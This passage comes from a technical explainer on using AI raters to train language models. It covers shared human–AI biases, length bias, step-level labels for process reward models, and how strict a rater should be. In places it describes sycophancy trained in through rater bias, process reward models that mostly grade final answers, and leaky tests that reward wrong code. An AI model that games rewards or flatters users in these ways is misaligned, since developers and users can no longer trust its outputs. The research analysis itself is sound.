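When people and the AI rater share the bias, their labels show no overall difference, and nothing prompts the developer to correct it. When only people have it, the developer sees a ten-point difference, treats it as the AI rater's error and trains the bias into the AI rater. Matching human labels helps only when the AI rater alone has the bias. The difference is ten points in that case too, so the developer can't tell from its size who is wrong.

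Both the crowdworkers and Claude 2's reward model sometimes preferred persuasive responses that agreed with a user's false belief, so this bias may be shared. The reward model may have learned this bias from people, since it was trained partly on human choices. Anthropic's crowdworkers also rewarded dead web links, an error that an AI rater need not make. The clearest example of a bias that only an AI rater has is a preference for text from its own model.

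A developer who ignores human labels avoids copying purely human errors, but keeps any bias the AI rater has and loses an easy way to notice it. A written instruction to choose the more helpful answer won't reveal that the rater rates its own style as more helpful. Testing the finished model won't reveal this either if the same rater or a closely related model does the grading.

A developer can use human labels to find an AI rater's bias only if the test includes cases where that bias would show up. For example, the developer can't detect self-preference if the rater wrote none of the answers in the test. Human labels also vary from one occasion to the next, so a small difference between human and AI labels may be due to chance.

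Written instructions can introduce biases too, so a developer could train a model to be sycophantic without using human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI rater turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then trained a small model on the resulting scores. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the criteria emphasized such a value than when they played it down. The researchers had searched for values likely to increase inappropriate agreement; emphasizing values picked at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

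### When is a longer answer better?

People and AI raters may both respond to length, but to different degrees. The six AI raters that Maia Polo and colleagues studied scored longer answers lower than people did, while many of the models tested on LLMBar seem to have favored longer answers too much. Before correcting for length, a developer needs to know how much of a preference depends on it.

One method is to estimate which answer people would prefer if both were the same length. A researcher records each choice along with the difference in length, and fits a curve of this kind:

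ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × (length of A − length of B)

P is the probability that the rater prefers model A's answer to model B's, and b measures how quickly that probability changes with length. When the answers are equally long, the last term is zero, so a alone determines the preference. If a is 0, each model would win half the time at equal length.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, RLAIF summaries beat the baseline 71% of the time, but only an estimated 59% of the time at equal length. In log-odds, their lead fell from about 0.90 to 0.36, so by this estimate length accounts for roughly 60% of the lead.

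A researcher can instead compare only answers of similar length, which avoids assuming the shape of the curve but leaves fewer pairs. When Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the AI raters still matched only 48.2% of the human labels after averaging both answer orders, so length was not their only weakness.

Both methods can remove merit along with the bias. Suppose two answers give the correct dose of a medicine, and one also warns against taking it with alcohol. The warning makes that answer longer and may also be why people prefer it. If longer answers usually contain more of what people need, the formula will attribute some of the value of that content to length. The equal-length estimate shows which model makes better use of a given number of words, but a user may want the answer with the warning.

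Changing the length directly gives a clearer test. A researcher could add a sentence that repeats an earlier one and see whether raters like the answer more. If they do, the preference is a bias, because the repetition gives the reader nothing new. The researcher could then add a useful fact instead, and a good rater should rate that answer higher. But more claims also mean more chances to be wrong, as the cautious texts in Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggest, so the rater still has to check the added text.

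Whether extra material is useful depends on the task. A summary should leave things out, while repair instructions that omit a step may be useless. Penalizing length everywhere would therefore be a mistake, even though it could do well on some tests. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, always choosing the shorter answer matches about 80% of the human labels, far more than the AI raters did, but the worse answer in those pairs is designed to look more impressive. In Anthropic's human comparisons, length alone predicted people's choices only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

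## How finely should AI feedback divide a response?

A rater who prefers the longer of two answers may have liked the extra material or merely put up with it, and one verdict on the whole answer can't show which. To find out, a developer can collect judgments on smaller parts, such as sentences, steps in a calculation, or error spans (the exact words that contain a mistake). People need more time to label smaller parts, so developers often choose the unit to fit their budget. Each judgment from an AI rater costs far less, so a developer who has it judge in the units people used may be copying a limit on money and patience that no longer applies.

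### How PRM800K divided a solution

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on single steps of mathematical solutions. They used it to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions to start a new line for each step, and counted each line as one step. "Let's call the numerator x" and "So 5x = 6x - 14" each count as a step.

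Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also moved the solution forward, and any other step was negative. The researchers included the neutral label so they could decide later how to treat doubtful steps. Counting neutral steps as positive worked best.

In nearly all of the data, labelers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues wanted to compare step labels with outcome supervision, in which a reward model learns only whether the whole solution was right. Labeling past the first mistake would have given step labels even more of an information advantage. Stopping there also limited the labelers' work, because without an easily checked answer, anyone checking a solution has to look for its first mistake anyway. In an early phase, labelers could replace a bad step with their own and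 continue, but they often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made little progress. The steps after a mistake may still be worth judging.

Step labels did help. When the PRM chose among 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Those two models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM supplied all the labels. Small reward models trained on its step labels did significantly better than those trained only on its labels for whole solutions. Both groups had the same rater and solutions, so the finer labels probably account for the difference.

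### One solution, three sets of labels

Monte Carlo labeling needs no human judge. A model starts from the end of a given step and tries to finish the solution K times:

score of a step = continuations from that step that reach the correct answer / K

Researchers often give each step a yes-or-no "hard" label, counting it as correct if at least one continuation from it reaches the right answer. This requires knowing the right answer, and it takes a lot of computing. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampling eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution means generating 80 continuations.

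Suppose a school has 15 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 4 pencils to each of 38 pupils. A model working out how many are left makes a mistake at step 4 and catches it at step 6. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Step | First-error convention | Each step judged separately | Monte Carlo successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 15 boxes of 12 pencils. | Correct | Correct | 8 of 8 |
| 2. 15 × 12 = 180 pencils. | Correct | Correct | 8 of 8 |
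| 3. Each of 38 pupils gets 4, so multiply 38 by 4. | Correct | Correct | 8 of 8 |
| 4. 38 × 4 = 142. | Wrong | Wrong | 5 of 8 |
| 5. 180 − 142 = 38 are left. | No label | Depends on the rule | 4 of 8 |
| 6. Check: 38 × 4 is 152, not 142. | No label | Correct | 8 of 8 |
| 7. 180 − 152 = 28 are left. | No label | Correct | 8 of 8 |

Hard Monte Carlo labels mark all seven steps as correct, including the slip, because the model often corrects it. Labels that follow the first-error convention record the slip but not the correction.

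Even a rater who judges every step needs a rule for step 5, which subtracts correctly from a wrong premise. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) checks whether a step is valid given the steps before it, and step 5 arguably is. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio, would label step 5 a "propagated error" because it relies on the earlier mistake, but would accept step 6 because it fixes that mistake. *VersaPRM* (2025) also allows a good step to correct an earlier one. But *AutoPRM* (2024) marks everything after the first significant error as incorrect, so it would mark steps 6 and 7 wrong even though both are true.

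These choices affect which solution a developer ends up with. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If a PRM gives 0.95 to each good step and 0.05 to the slip, the pencil solution scores about 0.04. A solution with seven good steps would score about 0.70, although both end at 28. The score also depends on the size of each step. If the model spread the same correct reasoning over 14 lines, each scoring 0.95, the total would drop to 0.49.

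### Two tests that rank the labels in opposite orders

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (January 2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared PRMs trained on three kinds of labels: Monte Carlo labels, labels from an AI rater (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and the human labels in PRM800K.

They first had each PRM choose the best of eight answers to questions from seven mathematics tests, and counted how often the chosen answer was correct. They then used a test that some of the same researchers had built. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions and asked mathematicians to find the earliest wrong step in each, if there was one. A rater's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones:

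F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed × accuracy on correct) / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on correct)

A rater that passes everything therefore scores zero.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best of eight | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| AI rater | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order of the three PRMs reverses between the two columns, but the ProcessBench column deserves more weight because its gaps are much larger. Only one point separates the PRMs on best of eight, and all three did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2.

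Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each test rewards. Best of eight checks only the final answer, and models often reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark. A PRM that catches these errors gives such solutions lower scores, so it may do worse on best of eight than a PRM that misses them.

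Monte Carlo labels suit best-of-eight selection because they estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, not whether the current step is correct. The researchers also found signs that several existing PRMs mostly graded the answer. In more than 40% of responses, those PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer usually appears.

### How much of the human advantage is a shared convention?

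In both PRM800K and ProcessBench, human annotators look for the first mistake in a solution. Zheng and colleagues chose this task for ProcessBench because the correctness of later steps can be "ambiguous or debatable", citing Lightman and colleagues. A PRM trained on PRM800K might therefore do well on ProcessBench partly because the two datasets share this labeling method.

The stopping rule alone can't explain the gap between human and Monte Carlo labels, because Zhang and colleagues also cut their Monte Carlo data off after the first step labeled wrong. The gap also appears on solutions that contain no mistake, where the rule for steps after a mistake doesn't apply. On OlympiadBench, another part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions, compared with 87.3% with human labels and 97.1% with AI labels. The Monte Carlo PRM had probably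 been trained to reject some correct steps, because they were labeled wrong when the completing model couldn't finish the solution from them. On grade-school problems, which such a model can usually finish, Monte Carlo labels did best of the three.

A shared convention is a more plausible explanation for the ten-point gap between human and AI labels. In all four parts of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on AI labels was better at accepting correct solutions and worse at locating errors. It may have missed real mistakes, or it may have learned a more lenient standard than the experts used.

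The human labels were also for different solutions than the Monte Carlo and AI labels. PRM800K, the human-labeled set, covers one OpenAI model's solutions to a single collection of problems, and the researchers deliberately showed labelers convincing solutions with wrong answers. Training a PRM on such plausible mistakes may teach it to find mistakes, whoever labels them. The Monte Carlo and AI labels share one set of solutions, written by Qwen models, so only the 6.4-point gap between them comes from changing the labels alone.

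More recent evidence comes from labels made without human raters. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. If a Lean step failed because of the mathematics and not just the syntax, they labeled that step and all later ones incorrect. They then trained the same small model on either these labels or PRM800K, with the same recipe and number of updates.

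| Test | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1, with no such training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
| LeanPRM-Bench | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| PRMBench | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

Human labels gave better results only on ProcessBench, where they brought a 4-billion-parameter model within two points of Claude Fable 5.1. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded Olympiad proofs, the same small model was 28 points behind. It seems to have learned something that fits ProcessBench especially well.

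Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of their deficit on ProcessBench comes from a difference in labeling conventions, though they haven't tested this. They label a true step as failing if it lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. In a related training run, their model more and more often flagged steps that came before the first error the experts had marked, which fits this explanation.

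But the result could also mean that the model learned from bad labels to reject good steps. When Claude Opus 5 checked 60 steps from the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 26 of them sound. ProcessBench's short solutions also resemble those in PRM800K, and that similarity would help a model trained on PRM800K even if the conventions differed.

Convention and familiar material together could add roughly eight points, based on the lead on ProcessBench. The gap between human and AI labels in the Qwen comparison is ten points, so a fit to the test could explain much of it, but probably not most of the Monte Carlo shortfall. To measure the effect of convention separately, researchers would need to label the same solutions under two sets of instructions and train a PRM on each set of labels.

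ProcessBench is also a poor test of how a rater handles steps that experts dispute. Its experts had doctoral-level training and could see reference solutions, yet the first three agreed on only 47.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. When they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more experts and dropped the solution if no three agreed, which removed about 30% of solutions overall.

### Cleaning up noisy step labels

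Zhang and colleagues combined two imperfect methods, keeping a solution only if Monte Carlo labeling and the AI rater put the first error in the same place. This kept about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the AI labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

Trained on a larger filtered set of 1.5 million samples, their 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points higher than the PRM trained on PRM800K. It also scored 67.6 on best of eight, finally beating the method of choosing the most common answer. A PRM can therefore do well on a test built from human labels without being trained on human step labels.

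The filter works because the two methods tend to fail in different ways, but it would also discard the pencil solution. An AI rater would probably flag step 4, while hard Monte Carlo labels would show no error. A PRM would then be trained on few solutions in which a model corrects itself. The filter also can't remove mistakes that both methods make, and both methods relied on Qwen models.

Ding and colleagues found that Monte Carlo labels place the first error too early when the model struggles with a question, because it tends to fail even from correct steps, and too late when a strong model recovers from mistakes. They adjusted each score for how often the model solved the question from scratch, and used graded labels just before the apparent error. A PRM trained this way scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. It did better on the two easier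 parts of the test but not on the two hardest. They also used ProcessBench to study the noise in the labels and compare settings, so their method may suit that test more than others.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts step scores for self-correction. An AI rater checks whether each successful continuation explicitly fixed the step in question. If it did, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step. In the pencil example, all five successes from step 4 must have fixed the wrong product, so the step's score would fall to zero. With one model writing the continuations, this method raised agreement with PRM800K's human labels from 61% to as much as 71%. Using a larger model to write them did not bring the same gain. Ordinary Monte Carlo labels matched the human labels 65.5% of the time with a mathematics model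 of 1.5 billion parameters and 63.1% with a general model of 32 billion.

Xie and colleagues treat a step's correctness as fixed and departures from the human labels as noise. That makes sense for a PRM that has to locate mistakes. But if the PRM is meant to help a solver decide whether to carry on or start again, five successes out of eight is useful information about step 4, and labeling the step "wrong" discards that information.

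### Separate labels for separate kinds of error

A step can be true and still add nothing. Under PRM800K's instructions, a harmless repetition is neutral, and *VersaPRM* would label it "OK". *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) counts redundancy as an error, one of the nine categories it tests. A PRM that has learned PRM800K's rule will therefore lose points on *PRMBENCH*, even if it detects the repetition.

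PRMBench also labels every step, and its solutions contain about two wrong steps on average. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instructed their rater to fail every step after the first error. PRMBench's usual score would penalize a rater for following that rule, so they used accuracy on the first error instead.

Splitting the label can improve training. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built a PRM that first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency with the question or earlier steps. It then uses those predictions to judge whether the step is both correct and useful. PRM800K's labelers had marked bad steps as negative but hadn't had time to record what was wrong, so the researchers asked a DeepSeek model to add that detail. They discarded its labels when it found nothing wrong with a step that people had rejected, so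 the human verdict stayed in place.

Trained only on this expanded version of PRM800K, the model scored 65.2 on ProcessBench, 6.7 points more than the best earlier model limited to PRM800K. Distinguishing the two kinds of error seems to have contributed little. A version trained on additional data scored 67.7 on PRMBench, and merging the two kinds lowered that only to 67.3. Predicting errors and usefulness together, instead of one after the other, lowered the score to 64.9.

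Some parts of a response are also much harder to judge consistently than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that search for information before they answer. In an audit of its AI-generated labels, agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches. For reasoning steps it was 0.12, little better than chance, because the rater had to decide whether a passage provided "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 is uncertain.

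### Marking errors in ordinary text

Prose has no numbered steps, so someone has to choose where to divide it. Professional translators sometimes mark each error in a translation. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers did something similar with answers to factual questions. They highlighted irrelevant or repetitive text and unsupported claims, and noted any missing information.

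Two workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words. But they agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and on whether a shorter piece, cut at commas and semicolons, contained something irrelevant. The researchers used those larger units for training and judged missing information across the whole answer. They chose the size of the unit based on how well the workers agreed, which seems a better reason than cost alone.

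Marking the errors in one answer and comparing four answers to the same question each took about six minutes, so whole-answer judgments did not save much time. Workers also agreed more often about particular errors than about which answer was better overall.

Wu and colleagues trained a language model using a separate reward model for each kind of error, and compared it with one given ordinary RLHF trained on the same workers' preferences. Their model gave the more complete answer on 19.5% of test questions and the less complete one on 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors. Overall preferences were closer, with 30.5% for their model, 24.5% for ordinary RLHF and the rest tied. With only 200 questions, that difference of 61 wins to 49 could be chance.

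A separate experiment on toxic language is a cleaner test of how finely to divide feedback, because both models were trained with the same automatic toxicity scorer. One model received a single reward for its whole output, and the other received a reward after every sentence, based on how much that sentence had changed the toxicity score. The average worst-case toxicity was 0.130 with a single reward and 0.081 with a reward for each sentence.

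### More information, but more chances to be wrong

Suppose an AI rater wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent. It will reject at least one step in about 40% of correct ten-step solutions. If the training data follow the first-error convention, wrongly rejecting step 2 also removes the eight correct steps after it. A rater that gives one verdict on the whole solution has only one chance to make this mistake, though it may reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

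How a developer combines the labels can introduce its own bias. Multiplying step scores, as Lightman and colleagues do, favors solutions with fewer steps. Wu and colleagues add rewards up, so each sentence that their factual reward model accepts raises the answer's total reward. Without the reward for relevance, their model copied long stretches of the source passages, and its answers became about three-quarters longer.

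A worker who compares two whole answers weighs relevance against completeness, even if nobody can see how. When workers label each kind of error separately, the designers choose the weights. The feedback still follows the workers' judgments of each kind of error, but the designers decide how much each kind matters. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and also less factual and less complete.

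An AI rater gives the developer more freedom than human raters did in choosing how finely to label a solution. In *ProJudge* (2025), a benchmark covering several disciplines, some solutions contain as many as eight wrong steps, and first-error labels would record only one of them. If an AI rater labels every step, the developer can later delete the labels after the first error to match PRM800K or ProcessBench. A developer who stores only the first error would have to label the solutions again to find the others.

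## How strict should an AI rater be?

Once a developer has chosen which parts of an answer to judge, someone has to decide how good those parts must be to pass. A rater's leniency is where it sets the pass mark, and its discrimination is how reliably it ranks better answers above worse ones. An unusual pass mark and poor discrimination both lower agreement with people, but they need different fixes.

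### Leniency and discrimination

In a hypothetical test, a person and an AI rater judge ten answers, one at each quality level from 1 to 10. The person passes answers of quality 5 or higher, and the AI rater passes those of 7 or higher. They disagree only about answers 5 and 6, so they agree on 80% of verdicts, and Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) is about 0.62. Yet they would rank every pair of answers the same way. If the developer lowers the AI rater's pass mark to 5, agreement rises to 100%.

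Suppose another AI rater passes the answers of quality 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. It passes as many answers as the person does and also agrees on 80% of verdicts, but it ranks a 2 above a 9, and changing its pass mark can't fix that.

It helps to report both the share of good answers a rater passes and the share of bad answers it fails. Moving the pass mark usually improves one rate and worsens the other, while getting better at telling good answers from bad can improve both. A single accuracy figure can hide extreme strictness, as Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. They had AI raters grade security reports on invented computer systems with planted weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. With one AI-written rubric, the rater failed 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which 90%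 of the reports are flawed, and 52% on a set split evenly between flawed and correct reports.

### What the pass mark does to training

A constant difference in strictness has no effect on training from comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores.

The difference also cancels when training measures each reward against a group average. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to one prompt. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the rater takes c points off every reward r, the average falls by c too:

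(rᵢ − c) − (average − c) = rᵢ − average

Pass/fail rewards are different because the pass mark turns quality into a 1 or a 0 before the averaging. If every answer in a group passes, or every answer fails, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that this holds even when every answer is unsafe.

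*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of the training update depends on how evenly the group splits. If k of G answers pass, the size is

√(k(G − k)) / G

The table applies this formula to eight invented answers at two points in training.

| Stage | Quality of the eight answers | Pass mark of 5 | Pass mark of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 4 pass, update 0.50 | None pass, update 0 |
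| Later | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | All pass, update 0 | 5 pass, update 0.48 |

With a lenient pass mark, the model learns at first but stops while its answers could still improve, and with a strict one it may never start learning. The pass mark determines which answers the model learns from, and the most useful mark rises as the model improves.

If each answer passes with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both passes and fails is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that this chance is highest when p is 50%. For groups of eight, it is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 10%, and 15% when p is 2%. Developers can discard groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails, and draw new prompts. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes instead giving every pass +1 and every fail −1, regardless of the other results in the group.

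A rater can also make random mistakes. Suppose it wrongly passes a share ρ⁺ of bad answers and wrongly fails a share ρ⁻ of good ones. A good answer then gets an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻, and a bad one gets ρ⁺. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that the difference, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, sets the strength of the learning signal. Wrongly passing 30% of bad answers therefore weakens the signal as much as wrongly failing 30% of good ones.

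In practice, though, leniency is rarely random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tests that miss certain bugs and so reward the same wrong code every time. Unlike random errors, these don't average out over training. Even so, the model trained on these tests improved, and the amount of wrong code that earned rewards stayed flat.

Consistent strictness can also distort what a model learns. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker failed every answer written in English, and a Qwen model got better at the task only after it learned to answer in Chinese. If a checker fails everything in some subject, the model can't learn that subject. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that training with rubrics is robust to an AI rater's errors, but it doesn't examine which errors harm training.

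### Too strict on research plans, too lenient on websites

AI raters can be stricter or more lenient than people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and recruited 25 machine learning experts to judge them. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared a plan the model wrote before training with one it wrote after, and said whether each plan satisfied each of ten rubric items. Three AI raters that newer models have since overtaken (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) also graded the plans.

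The AI raters failed 89–98% of the items that most experts had failed, but passed only 22–49% of those that most experts had passed. Goel and colleagues think the two groups treated partly met items differently. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all.

Despite these very different pass marks, every rater found a similar improvement:

| Rater | Items passed before training | Items passed after training | Gain in points |
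|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 73.8% | 79.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 40.9% | 5.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.2% | 30.2% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 23.2% | 5.1 |

The experts' figures cover 100 goals, while the AI raters' cover the full test set. A developer could have learned from any of these raters that training had helped, but the raters would have disagreed about whether a given plan was good enough to use.

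Much of GPT-5's disagreement with the experts seems to have been about strictness. It matched them on only 40% of rubric items for the trained model's plans, but it agreed with them 75% of the time about which plan was better overall. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with them about the better plan only 50% of the time, so a more lenient pass mark alone wouldn't have made it agree with the experts.

Goel and colleagues found that smaller models, like the one that graded plans during training, were instead too lenient, so they told the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before marking the items. This made it stricter and brought its grades closer to those of larger models.

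In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) also had to correct a lenient rater. Their system has a model browse a bank's or clothing shop's website as a simulated customer, then suggests improvements, such as showing numeric sizes beside letter sizes. Three doctoral students with industry experience reviewed recordings of the visits and judged whether each of 43 suggestions would make a real difference to that customer. GPT-5.4 approved 43% of the suggestions that the students had rejected.

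The researchers added one instruction, telling GPT-5.4 to "BE VERY HARSH" and reject anything that three people would not all approve. Kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.48, a small change for a sample of 43. They were comparing the model's ratings with the majority's verdict, not a unanimous one, so the instruction corrected one bias by introducing another.

It may have gone too far. GPT-5.5, a later model, reached a kappa of 0.59 and approved 64% of the system's suggestions in the main experiment, compared with 45% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 may be better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, or its threshold for approval may just be closer to the human raters'.

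### Leniency in search evaluation

Developers of search engines increasingly use language models to judge which passages answer a query. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on two standard sets of human relevance grades. The models graded 45–67% of passages higher than people had and 5–12% lower.

A stricter pass mark would not have solved this, because the models were about as confident in their wrong approvals as in their correct ones. Demanding more confidence would have removed good passages along with bad. The researchers also showed the models pairs of passages in both orders. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right 85–93% of the time. But its choice changed with the order in 24–45% of pairs, including nearly a third of those that set one of the best passages against an irrelevant one.

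Generous labels can still be useful for comparing search engines. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that AI labels were adequate for comparing engines on measures that depend on how high the relevant documents rank, but not on how many of the first ten results are relevant or what share of all relevant documents appear in those ten.

### Does strictness come from the model or the rubric?

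Asgari and colleagues tested different rubrics with the same AI rater and security reports. With hand-written checks, 96–98% of correct reports passed, compared with 2–8% with AI-written checks. Many of the AI-written checks required things nobody had asked for, such as a recommended fix. A report had to pass every check, so one unreasonable requirement was enough to fail it. With another AI-written rubric, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

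With no rubric, three Claude models passed every correct report but also passed 75–100% of the reports that had missed a security problem. Changing the model made little difference with either set of checks, but it made a large difference when the researchers asked for a general score from 1 to 5 and passed only reports that scored 5. Claude Haiku 5.5 then passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 56.2% and Opus 5.5 79.2%.

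All three models came from one company, so models from different developers may vary more. But the result may explain why the research-plan and website studies had opposite results. The research-plan raters used a checklist on which any weakness was a reason to fail an item. GPT-5.4 answered a broad question about whether a suggestion would help, which made it easy to say yes.

Missing instructions may also make AI raters strict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that three current low-cost models gave lower average scores than people did on six of seven graded tests. On essays by English learners, 36% of the human scores were in the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% of any model's scores. The human raters may have followed conventions that the AI raters' instructions left out, though the researchers call this explanation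 exploratory.

### Cutting false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and uses AI raters to look for problems in their output, such as factual errors, unsafe advice and excessive praise. Analysts examine what the raters flag. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate this work. After a vendor upgraded one rater's underlying model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the tools' answers hadn't got worse. When another model rechecked 140,000 failures from six months of ratings, it failed to confirm 94% of them.

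The team changed 21 raters in three ways. They softened many of the rubrics, so that a response failed only if the fault was unambiguous, affected most of the response, or showed in the response as a whole. They chose a model for each rater separately. For most raters, they ran the model up to five times and raised a main alert only if every run failed the response.

The old rubric for excessive praise shows why softening the rubric helped. Three or more phrases of praise in a short span were enough to fail a response, so the rater flagged warm feedback that also gave a student specific corrections. In the new rubric, the count is supporting evidence and can't fail a response by itself.

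To check that they hadn't made the raters too lenient, the researchers wrote 570 severe failures that the raters should always catch. They also ran the raters on 2,482 invented edge cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the edge cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were real) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by rater | 73–100% | 100% |

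A more lenient pass mark can remove flags but can't find new failures, so the rise from 24 to 43 suggests that the raters also got better at telling failures from acceptable responses. The team had also tightened the wording of nine rubrics to target particular failures. The rater for mathematical errors, for example, went from catching 73% of its severe cases to all of them.

The researchers tuned the raters on the same edge cases they used to measure the improvement, and they audited the two sets of flags by different methods. They also can't say how much each change contributed to the improvement. The raters caught every severe failure, but that doesn't show they still catch moderate ones, which a softer rubric is more likely to miss.

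### Weighing the two kinds of error

The right pass mark depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a response has probability p of being a real failure, a false alarm costs F and a missed failure costs M. Flagging the response is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a failure is as bad as raising a false alarm, the rater should flag anything that is more likely than not to be a failure. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the rater should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being a failure.

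At MagicSchool, each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. If checking a flag took five minutes, the analysts would have spent about 14 hours checking flags for every real failure they found under the old system, and about ten minutes under the new one. False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. If one response in 1,000 is a real failure and a rater wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the analysts will see about ten false alarms for each real failure, even if the rater catches every real failure.

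MagicSchool's raters could be lenient because they work after the fact, while a separate system alerts teachers to dangerous messages as students send them. Rohlfs and colleagues say that it would be wrong for the alert system to count a failure only when every run fails. One lenient run could then keep a teacher from hearing about a student in danger.

The same reasoning supports a strict pass mark for website suggestions. A bad suggestion could waste up to two weeks of an engineer's time, while a team with more suggestions than it can build loses little by rejecting a good one. For research plans, the mark should depend on who will use them. A supervisor can help a student repair a partly adequate plan, but a hospital shouldn't begin a trial from one. In training, the developer also needs a mark that some of the model's current answers meet and others don't, so the same rater may need a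 different mark for deciding what to release.

### When is human leniency worth copying?

People's leniency is worth copying when it reflects something about the answer that the written standard misses. Asgari and colleagues found a clear case in RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether answers were faithful to their sources. An AI rater passed 81% of the answers that people had judged faithful when it had no checklist, but only 41% when it used ten AI-written checks. About half of the faithful answers to questions failed one check, which prohibited any inference beyond what the source directly supported. Answering a question from several passages usually requires some inference, so people were right to allow it.

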